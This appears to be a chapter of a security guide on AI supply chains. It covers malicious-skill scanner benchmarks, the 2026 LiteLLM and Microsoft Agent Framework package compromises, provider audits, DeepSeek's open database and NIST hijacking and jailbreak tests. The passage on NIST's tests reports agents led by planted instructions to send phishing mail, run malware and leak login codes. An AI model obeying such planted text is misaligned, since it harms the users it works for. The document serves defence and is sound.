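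A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled samples, and the choice of samples can change which scanner looks best. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills from real attacks but only 21.6% of the whole malicious set, most of which a language model had generated from known attack patterns. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills from real attacks, and most of the 703 used a fake prerequisite to deliver malware that antivirus engines recognise. VirusTotal caught only 9% of the 33 skills from real attacks that mainly stole credentials.

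Scanners that used a language model caught more malicious skills but raised more false alarms. The full version of Sentry's scanner did best overall, catching 98.4% of the malicious skills and flagging 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones (23.4%). VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills, but its false-alarm rate is probably higher than this suggests, because all 4,000 had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal.

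Scanners also do worse on skills from unfamiliar sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections of skills and trained simple text classifiers on some of them. On the collections kept out of training, the best classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, evidently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of danger. SkillFortify, a scanner by Bhardwaj, flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills in this test, although it had raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills generated for its own evaluation.

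*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Its results complete a comparison of how Cisco's scanner, without its language model, performed across several tests.

| Test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| Li and colleagues, on SkillTrustBench | 79% | 30% |
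| Guo and colleagues | 36% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, on HarmfulSkillBench | 2.5% | None in the benchmark |
| Wang and colleagues, on collections kept out of training | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Settings explain part of the spread. Truong-Le's team counted any alert as a detection, while Wang's counted only serious alerts and gave the scanner just the main instruction file. But Li's team got detection rates of 79% and 2.5% on its two benchmarks using the same configuration. A buyer who sees a single detection rate in a vendor's brochure should ask which skills the scanner was tested on and how many harmless ones it flagged.

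New attacks may be harder to detect than any of these samples. Collections of real attacks contain only those already caught, and scanner makers may have since written rules for them. Guo's team kept a generated skill only if its harmful behaviour appeared during a test run, which favours attacks that act quickly. An attacker can also test a new skill on public scanners and revise it until it passes. A benchmark score is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well a scanner will do against a careful attacker.

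### How many alerts are correct

As with model files, even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry scans 100,000 skills with SkillDetonate's detection rate of 87% and false-alarm rate of 2%, which come from different tests. In the surveys of skills, the malicious share was 0.16% across a large collection and 11.9% on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

| | 0.16% malicious | 11.9% malicious |
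|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 11,900 |
| Correct alerts (87% of these) | 139 | 10,353 |
| Missed malicious skills | 21 | 1,547 |
| Harmless skills | 99,840 | 88,100 |
| False alarms (2% of these) | 1,997 | 1,762 |
| All alerts | 2,136 | 12,115 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 6.5% | 85% |

The scanner is equally good in both columns. In the first, harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by 624 to one, so wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless skills produces far more alerts than the malicious skills do. The 6.5% share of correct alerts is also uncertain. It could range from about 26%, if the false-alarm rate is 0.4%, down to about 2%, if the rate is 5.7%.

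If the registry automatically blocked every flagged skill, it would block about 14 harmless skills for each malicious one at the lower share of malicious skills. Publishers would complain, and users would look for ways around the block. During a mass upload like ClawHavoc, it would block only about one harmless skill for every six malicious ones, so temporary automatic blocking would be easier to justify. At other times, the registry could automatically block exact matches with known malware, where false alarms should be very rare, and hold other flagged skills for human review.

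The same alerts are much more useful for choosing which skills people should review. The flagged skills make up 2.1% of the total but include 87% of the malicious ones. At 40 minutes per skill, the pace of Liu's labelling team, reviewing the 2,136 flagged skills would take about 1,400 hours, compared with about 67,000 hours for all 100,000. This only works if the false-alarm rate is low. At the lower share of malicious skills, a scanner with the error rates of Sentry's full version would raise about 23,500 alerts, of which one in 150 would be correct. Reviewers who find 149 harmless skills for each malicious one are likely to start approving flagged skills without reading them.

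A registry can reduce reviewers' workload by flagging only the most suspicious add-ons. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a scan of about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces, using a deliberately strict threshold. People reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed that 131 were malicious and another 80 were tools made for attacking other systems. Other scanners had missed many of the malicious skills. However, a strict threshold also misses more attacks, and nobody knows how many malicious skills remained among those the team did not review.

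Combining two scanners involves a similar choice. Suppose two scanners each have rates of 87% and 2%, and their errors are independent. At the lower share of malicious skills, the registry could use either of two rules:

- If it acts when either scanner raises an alert, it catches 157 of the 160 malicious skills but gets about 3,950 false alarms. Under 4% of its alerts are correct.
- If it acts only when both raise an alert, it catches 121 and gets about 40 false alarms. About 75% of its alerts are correct.

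Real scanners make correlated errors, because the same legitimate download can trigger two scanners and the same disguise can hide malicious code from both. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for ordinary software packages with defences against injected instructions. Acting on an alert from either tool could catch every malicious skill, but only by also flagging nearly all the harmless ones. Requiring alerts from both eliminated false alarms in some pairs, but those pairs caught at most 5% of the malicious skills. Neither tool in a pair could assess whether a skill's stated task justified its code.

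Giving one reviewer all the evidence works better than counting votes. Truong-Le and colleagues had a group of language models judge the same 140 skills with different evidence.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's text | 54 | 21 |
| Text and pattern-matching results | 28 | 3 |
| Text and a record of a test run | 63 | 5 |
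| All three | 68 | 5 |

The record of what the skill did in the test run helped most. The system still raised false alarms on five of 60 harmless skills, a rate of 8.3%. At that rate, in a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious, under 2% of its alerts would be correct, so this system too would need people to check its alerts.

The retailer has only a few add-ons to check, so it can handle false alarms easily. If a scanner flags the returns skill, someone can read the cited lines in a few minutes. A clean result is less reassuring than it seems. In the example where 0.16% of skills are malicious, a clean scan lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 0.16% to about 0.02%. Neither figure applies to a skill that someone wrote to attack this retailer and tested against public scanners first. The retailer should therefore scan the skill in addition to doing its own review.

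## Protecting software packages and the release process

The retailer can read every line of its returns skill, but the 32 software packages behind its inference server contain far too much code to read in full. It has to rely largely on the package makers' release processes. In 2026, attackers used those processes to put malware into several well-known AI packages.

### From source code to a user's machine

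Developers usually keep a package's source code in a repository on a site such as GitHub. To publish a new version, they start a build pipeline, a series of automated steps on a rented machine. The pipeline fetches the code and the tools it needs, runs tests and security scans, packs the result into files, and uploads them to a registry, normally PyPI for Python packages. A user's installer, such as pip, downloads the package from there, along with any other packages it depends on. Unless the user or a lock file specifies a version, a fresh installation gets the newest one.

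The registry accepts uploads from anyone with the right credential, often an API token, which is a long password that works until someone revokes it. Developers commonly store the token in the pipeline's settings, where other programs in the pipeline may be able to read it. Anyone who steals the token can upload a file from any computer without changing the source code. Control of the repository is at least as useful to an attacker, because it lets them change what the pipeline builds and publishes.

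### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 AI services. Many companies run it as a gateway that holds their keys for these services. The retailer might use it to reach its translation model.

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that many pipelines run to look for vulnerabilities. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) explains that Trivy's repository had an automated workflow that ran code proposed by outsiders and gave it access to the project's secrets. Attackers used this workflow to steal a token and take over the repository. On 19 March they published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), they also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's plugin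 for GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that anyone with enough access can move, so pipelines that requested an older version by its tag received malicious code too.

The attackers used credentials from each theft to carry out the next. Between 20 and 22 March, a self-spreading program stole publishing tokens for npm, the JavaScript registry, and used them to release infected versions of dozens of packages. On 23 March, the attackers reached tools made by the security company Checkmarx.

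LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three causes of the attack that came through Trivy: the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. A malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the PyPI token and send it to the attackers, who used it to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly.

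| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | A developer reports the malware on GitHub |
| 12:44 | Fake comments flood the report, and the attackers close it |
| 13:11 to 13:38 | PyPI quarantines the package (accounts differ) |
| 15:27 | PyPI has deleted both versions and makes LiteLLM available again |

Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also added a .pth file, a settings file that can contain code and that Python reads at startup, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and login keys, and installed a program that could fetch more malware. If it found suitable credentials for a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines managed together), it tried to spread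 to every machine in the cluster.

The attackers were exposed by a bug in their malware, which might otherwise have stayed available for much longer. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Callum McMahon, a developer at FutureSearch, tested an add-on that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started a new Python process, which started the malware again, and his computer ran out of memory. After he reported it, the attackers posted 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds and used a LiteLLM founder's account to close the report.

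### How long the malware was available, and how many people got it

LiteLLM's founders wrote that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. That would put the quarantine at about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon's report. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, and Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. It puts the quarantine at 13:11 if counted from the first upload, or 13:24 if counted from the second. LiteLLM repeats the 40-minute figure in its *Security Update* (2026) but, as a safety margin, advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

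Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day. If everyone who downloaded it during three hours had received a malicious version, the total would have been

3,400,000 × 3 ÷ 24 = 425,000.

PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and most of the difference can be explained.

| Assumption | Downloads |
|---|---|
| 3.4 million a day, for three hours | 425,000 |
| The same rate, for 2 hours 32 minutes | 359,000 |
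| PyPI's average rate of about 1,700 a minute, for 2 hours 32 minutes | 258,000 |
| PyPI's count of the malicious versions | More than 119,000 |

The 3.4 million downloads appear to come from a busy day. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports 3,408,615 downloads for a single day, while PyPI's usual figure of 15 to 20 million a week averages 2.1 to 2.9 million a day. The last drop in the table, from 258,000 to 119,000, is mainly due to pinning. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the newest version, while the rest installed the older version they requested.

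The number of victims could be lower or higher than the 119,000 downloads. A pipeline that runs every ten minutes can download the same package many times in a morning, and version 1.82.7 did no harm on machines that never loaded the gateway module. But a company that downloaded the package once and copied it into an internal registry or a container image could have spread it to hundreds of machines.

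Ten open-source projects, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, responded that day by filing security reports or changing their requirements to exclude the two versions. These responses show that the projects depended on LiteLLM, but not that they lost data. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made container) were safe because its build pinned dependencies.

Later estimates of the damage are much larger. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, gives 434,000 pipelines. That is more than three times PyPI's download count, so it must include more than direct downloads,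 such as copies or other pipelines at the same organisations. "Exposed" means that attackers could have taken the credentials, whether or not they used them.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process within a week. The security vendor Penligent lists isolated build environments, short-lived credentials for PyPI and signatures on Docker images among the changes. The company also pinned Trivy to a known version. These changes addressed the causes of the March attack, but in October an attacker took control of the new pipeline.

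*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub did not ask the attacker for two-factor authentication because the owner had already passed it when creating the token.

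The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's repositories to steal two engineers' tokens. The attacker tried to change the release repository through the normal approval process and, when that failed, used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. The pipeline then fetched its code from a malicious repository. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

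Normally, approval had to come from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish a version, so that it could release fixes more often. The change probably made the attack easier to hide, but the attack may not have required it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

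The malicious version, 1.107.0, went out at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI stopped offering it at 13:23, after 1 hour 43 minutes. LiteLLM did not remove the Docker images until 14:20 because it had to wake the people with access. This time the official images also contained the malware, since the same pipeline had built them. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, notes that the tags `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to infected images.

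Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads, citing the security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on 26 October. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but nobody has identified the October attacker.

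### Microsoft Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that they appeared at 20:35 and 21:08 UTC and that both were gone by about 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says they were gone by about 21:20. Malicious versions were therefore available for about 45 to 55 minutes.

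The attacker had probably bypassed Microsoft's normal release process. Microsoft usually publishes two files for each version, along with a companion package with the same number. Version 1.26.1 had one file, no companion, and no matching release in the source repository. As of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how it happened, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). Earlier in the year an attacker had stolen the PyPI token for another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read's team found no link between the cases.

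Agent Framework had 41,000 downloads a week, or about four a minute, so roughly 220 people or pipelines would have downloaded it in 55 minutes. The malware sent stolen data to a free web service that stops accepting data after 100 requests, and Read's team confirmed that the service captured no more than 50. One machine could have sent several of these requests, but each one could also have contained working keys to a company's cloud.

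| | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Agent Framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Stolen PyPI token | Control of the release pipeline | Unconfirmed; probably a direct upload |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 43 min | 45 to 55 min |
| Malicious downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 | Unknown; perhaps 220 at most |
| Ran when any Python program started | Version 1.82.8 only | Yes | Yes |

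The shrinking times suggest faster detection, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine Telnyx, a telephone package that the March attackers infected three days after LiteLLM. The response also came too late for people who installed the package in the first hour or two. Aikido considers build pipelines the most exposed, because they often reinstall packages on every run and have access to valuable keys.

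### Which defences would have stopped these attacks

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Agent Framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users pin versions by hash | Yes, unless they updated that day | Yes, unless they updated that day | Yes, unless they updated that day |
| The maker uses short-lived publishing credentials | Probably | No | Probably, if the attacker had a stolen token |
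| Users require build provenance | Yes, if LiteLLM had published it | Perhaps | Probably, if Microsoft had published it |
| The maker isolates the steps of its build | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Users wait three days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A lock file pins every package to an exact version and hash, and the installer rejects anything else. A team that had locked LiteLLM 1.82.6 before the March attack would have stayed on that version. PyPI points out that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't create a secure lock file, because it records only versions. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` record the hashes as well.

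Pinning only a version number is weaker than pinning a hash. The attackers moved Trivy's tags, and until July 2026 PyPI let a package's publisher add files to releases of any age. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. For Docker images, the equivalent of a hash is the digest, which identifies one image even if its tags later point elsewhere.

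A hash cannot show that a new version is safe. Snyk notes that the malicious LiteLLM files passed pip's hash check, because the attackers had uploaded them with a genuine credential and PyPI listed the correct hashes for them. A team that updated its lock file on the morning of 24 March would have pinned the malicious version.

**Short-lived publishing credentials.** With Trusted Publishing, a registry is configured in advance to accept a package from one pipeline. The pipeline proves its identity for each release and gets a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token to steal. This would probably have stopped the March attackers, who uploaded the files from outside the pipeline. However, malware inside the pipeline could still request and use a credential if it ran in a step with permission to publish. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline published the malware, so the registry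 had no reason to refuse it.

Trusted Publishing also depends on how the registry identifies the pipeline. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom Security found npm recognised a repository by its name rather than its permanent identifier. Because names can change hands, someone who acquired a name that npm still trusted could have published the package without stealing anything. Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads combined. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Makers should therefore remove old publishing permissions when they rename, move or delete a repository.

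**Build provenance** is a record of the source code and build service that produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, defines three levels of provenance. At level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so a developer cannot easily forge it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing key.

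A file uploaded with a stolen token would have no such record, or one that names the wrong pipeline. Provenance would therefore have exposed the March upload, and probably the Agent Framework ones, if the makers normally published it and the user's installer rejected files without it. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that in the October case its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a provenance record would also have been genuine. The record could have helped only if it named the malicious repository that supplied the code and somebody compared that name with the usual one.

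LiteLLM has since stopped keeping a permanent key for signing its images. That makes the key harder to steal, but a signature from a hijacked pipeline would still be valid.

**Isolated builds.** The most direct remedy for the March attack would have been to run LiteLLM's security scan in a separate environment without the PyPI token, so that the malicious Trivy could not steal it. Isolation did not stop the October attacker, who controlled the repositories and could change the pipeline's instructions. To prevent that attack, LiteLLM needed to revoke the exposed key in May and give its coding agents a token that could do nothing except propose changes to a few repositories. The retailer limited its refund key to €50 for the same reason.

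An installer can enforce a waiting period by ignoring any version published within the last few days. PyPI gives three days as an example, and current versions of pip and uv, another Python installer, support such a setting. Even a one-day wait would have protected users from all the malicious LiteLLM and Agent Framework versions. A three-day wait leaves more time for reports made over a weekend.

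Waiting before installing a new release helps only if someone finds the malware during the wait. Snyk dates the theft of LiteLLM's token to 24 March, five days after the malicious Trivy release. If that date is right, a three-day wait would have ended before LiteLLM's pipeline fetched the malicious release, whereas pinning Trivy to an earlier version would have prevented the download.

If everyone waited to install new releases, malware would probably be detected somewhat more slowly, but waiting would still help. McMahon found the malware in March only because he had installed it. But researchers also scan new uploads to PyPI without waiting for a victim, and reports from a group of trusted researchers triggered the automatic quarantine of Telnyx.

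### When to wait and when to update at once

Waiting to install updates leaves known vulnerabilities open. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed one that could let an outsider read or change the gateway's database without logging in. Penligent reports that attackers tried to exploit it about 36 hours after the advisory reached the main vulnerability feeds. If the fix had come out with the advisory, a user with a strict three-day wait would have remained exposed for another day and a half after that attempt. LiteLLM had other serious flaws that year. Tetrate, which sells a rival product, counts at least six LiteLLM CVEs for 2026 in *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026), two of which CISA lists as exploited.

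The time available for patching is also getting shorter. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can use AI agents to work out how to exploit a flaw from the public fix before most users have installed it. The company is setting up a private registry to provide fixes for the worst flaws before those fixes are released publicly.

Suppose that the makers of a popular web server had released a fix for a critical flaw on 21 October 2026, the day of the second LiteLLM compromise. A company that installed every update immediately could have got both that fix and the LiteLLM malware. One that delayed everything for three days would have avoided the malware but left its website vulnerable until 24 October. Neither policy suits both cases, so the retailer needs to treat them differently:

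1. By default, every new version waits three days. The team then reviews it and pins it by hash.
2. A version skips the wait only if a security advisory describes a serious flaw in the version the retailer runs, and an attacker could reach that flaw in the retailer's system. A release note that says "urgent security fix" is not enough, because anyone who can publish a malicious version can also write its release note.
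3. Before installing an urgent fix, the team confirms that the advisory names this exact version and that the source repository contains a matching release. It tries the fix on a machine with no real keys, then installs it by hash the same day. Other packages keep waiting.
4. If the team cannot finish these checks in time, it reduces the exposure first, for example by blocking outside access to the affected service.

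Here is how the rule would have handled the releases of 2026:

| Release | Advisory for a serious flaw? | Decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | No | Wait | PyPI removed them within hours |
| LiteLLM 1.83.7 | Yes | Install the same day | Attacks began about 36 hours after the advisory spread |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | No | Wait | PyPI removed it in under two hours |
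| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | No | Wait | PyPI removed them in under an hour |

An attacker might exploit the rule by publishing a false advisory along with the malware. The March attackers controlled a LiteLLM founder's GitHub account, so they could have posted one there. The retailer should therefore look for confirmation from a second party, such as CISA or the researcher who found the flaw. It should also check how its own update tools handle the waiting period. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular programs that propose updates, skip it for security fixes by default. Skipping it is useful if a person then carries out the checks in step 3, but risky if the update installs automatically.

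## Assessing a hosted AI service and the official checks on it

The retailer can hold back a software update for three days, but it can't do the same for changes to its translation model, which runs on the provider's servers. The retailer has to assess the provider instead, using what it can see from outside, what the provider will show it, and what auditors and governments have checked.

### What a buyer can examine

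| Area | What to ask the provider for | What the retailer can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | A recent scan of every address and port that the internet can reach | Public records of the provider's web addresses |
| Access controls | Which staff can read messages, and how they log in | Whether its own account offers two-factor login and limited keys |
| Data handling | What the provider stores, where, for how long, and whether it trains on it | The contract and the account's storage settings |
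| Subcontractors | Names, locations and the data each one receives | The provider's public list, if it has one |
| Audit reports | The full report, including its scope and any failed tests | Whether the report covers the service it is buying |
| Incident history | Cause, date of discovery and repair of each incident | News reports, security advisories and regulators' decisions |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of new model versions, subcontractors and storage locations | Its own test messages, sent regularly |

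The retailer should get written permission before it scans the provider's systems, since an unannounced scan may break the contract or the law. A provider that refuses can at least describe its own scans and how often it runs them.

Subcontractors need as much attention as the provider. The attacker who tampered with Cursor's extension marketplace in October 2026 got in through an AI supplier that had exposed a key. It also helps to know who noticed past incidents. A provider that found its own leak within an hour may be a better choice than one with no recorded incidents, because the second may not be looking for them.

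Some providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which is the closest a hosted service comes to pinning. The retailer can also keep 200 messages with approved translations, resend the messages every night, and compare the new translations with the approved ones. Models vary their wording, so a few differences are normal, but a sudden increase would suggest that the provider has changed something.

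The retailer can also limit what it sends by having a program replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders before a message leaves its servers, then restore them in the translation. A leak at the provider would then reveal a complaint about a late parcel but usually not who wrote it. The retailer also needs to be careful with the returned text, since a compromised provider could add an instruction to pay a refund.

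### What certifications test

Many providers answer a security questionnaire with a certificate. The commonest documents cover different things:

| Document | What the assessor examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I report | The design of the provider's security controls on one date | Whether the controls worked afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the controls worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months | Systems outside the agreed scope, and later changes |
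| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How the provider identifies and manages security risks | A full technical test of each server |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the provider governs its AI work, including risk and impact assessments | Whether a particular model resists attack |
| Penetration test report | Whether hired testers could break in during a fixed period | Anything the testers had no time or permission to try |

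A SOC 2 report, which follows an American accounting standard, is often the most informative of these documents because it describes individual tests and their results. Security is the only compulsory subject. The provider chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing, and also decides which parts of its system the review covers.

A reader should therefore begin with the system description, which may cover an older product. Many providers also exclude their cloud host and other suppliers from the audit, in which case the retailer needs those companies' reports as well. A report for the year to 30 June 2026 contains no tests of a service that the provider launched in July. To cover the period after the report ends, providers often supply a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

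None of these standards requires an auditor to test whether the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a customer's message, so a provider can hold every certificate in the table and still offer a model that is easy to manipulate. If the retailer wants this test, it has to request it specifically or run it itself.

### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as leading American models, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. Within days, the company's chat app rose to first place in Apple's App Store (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*). In the same week, DeepSeek paused new sign-ups, blaming a "large-scale malicious attack".

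Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's suddenly popular service from outside. They found about 30 subdomains (separate addresses under the company's main one) that anyone could reach. Most hosted ordinary content such as the chatbot, a status page and technical documentation. The team then looked beyond ports 80 and 443, the numbered channels that websites normally use, and found ports 8123 and 9000 open. Both led to a database that required no password, which the team had found within minutes.

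The researchers used the database's web page to list its tables. One table, log_stream, contained more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, with users' chats and API keys in plain text. An intruder would have had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to copy other files from the server. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there. It reported the problem to DeepSeek, which promptly closed the access, and it published its account on 29 January.

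DeepSeek has not publicly established how long the database was open or whether anyone else copied it. The earliest entries date from two weeks before R1's release, so the company may have made the mistake before the rush began, but the entries don't show when outsiders could first reach the database. The case is therefore not proof that a hurried launch caused the exposure. The surge in use made the exposure more serious, because more people's chats could end up in the logs. Wiz looked at DeepSeek because the company was in the news, so the surge also made discovery more likely.

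| Check before launch | Would it have found the database? |
|---|---|
| Scan of the usual web ports | No, because the database answered on 8123 and 9000 |
| Scan of every port on every subdomain | Yes, if the database was already open |
| Review of firewall and database settings | Yes, on the same condition |
| SOC 2 Type II audit | Perhaps, if the logging system was in scope |
| Search for hidden code in R1's files | No |
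| Tests of R1's replies | No |

A full port scan is cheap. Each address has 65,535 possible ports of the relevant kind, so 30 addresses have

30 × 65,535 ≈ 1.97 million.

A port scan at 1,000 ports a second would take about 33 minutes. A second program can then check whether each open port responds without a password. DeepSeek would have needed to repeat the scan every day, because one changed setting can open a port after launch. Someone should also have read a sample of the logs. Removing keys and chats from the logs before storing them would have left much less to steal, even from an open database.

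### Server security, model behaviour and control over data

Closing the database did not settle whether DeepSeek was safe to use, and the US government later tested how its models behaved. In September 2025, the standards agency NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones.

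Its security tests covered agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent reads while it works for someone else. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get round the model's safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

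Absolute rates are more useful to a buyer than the 12-fold ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one task, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. A support agent that fails 4% of the time is still unsafe if it can issue unlimited refunds. NIST describes a separate exercise in which attackers made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models (the most capable available) and succeeded at least once against every one.

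The announcement was also political, and quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measured gaps are still large enough to take seriously, but they don't necessarily apply to every model from China. A later NIST assessment found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models NIST had evaluated.

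The centre ran the DeepSeek models on machines it controlled, so it did not test DeepSeek's servers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, did not assess them either, since it covered only capability and cost. It does show why outside testing is useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, but in the centre's tests, some of them unpublished, it matched one about eight months old.

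A provider with excellent security can still be legally obliged to hand data to a government, or have no valid legal basis for collecting it. According to Nolan, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Ireland's regulator made similar enquiries, and the app disappeared from some Italian app stores.

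Which of these problems a company faces depends on how it uses the model. A company that uses DeepSeek's own app relies on DeepSeek's servers and is exposed to the laws that bind DeepSeek. If it rents the same model from a European host, the host's security and legal position matter instead. If it downloads the weights, it has to secure the servers itself. The model's weakness against hijacking is in the weights, so it is present in all three cases, although a host can add filters.

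### The American testing framework

The main US check on new models concerns whether a model can help people attack others. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit.

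A model's hacking ability may be unrelated to how well its provider secures the service. On a benchmark built from 285 difficult hacking challenges, the testing centre found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%, and it estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score at 32%. GPT-5.5 could therefore be more useful to both attackers and defenders, but a buyer could not use either score to find out whether OpenAI or DeepSeek had left a database open.

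One part of the order does concern platform security. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which government and industry volunteers find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next year's budget.

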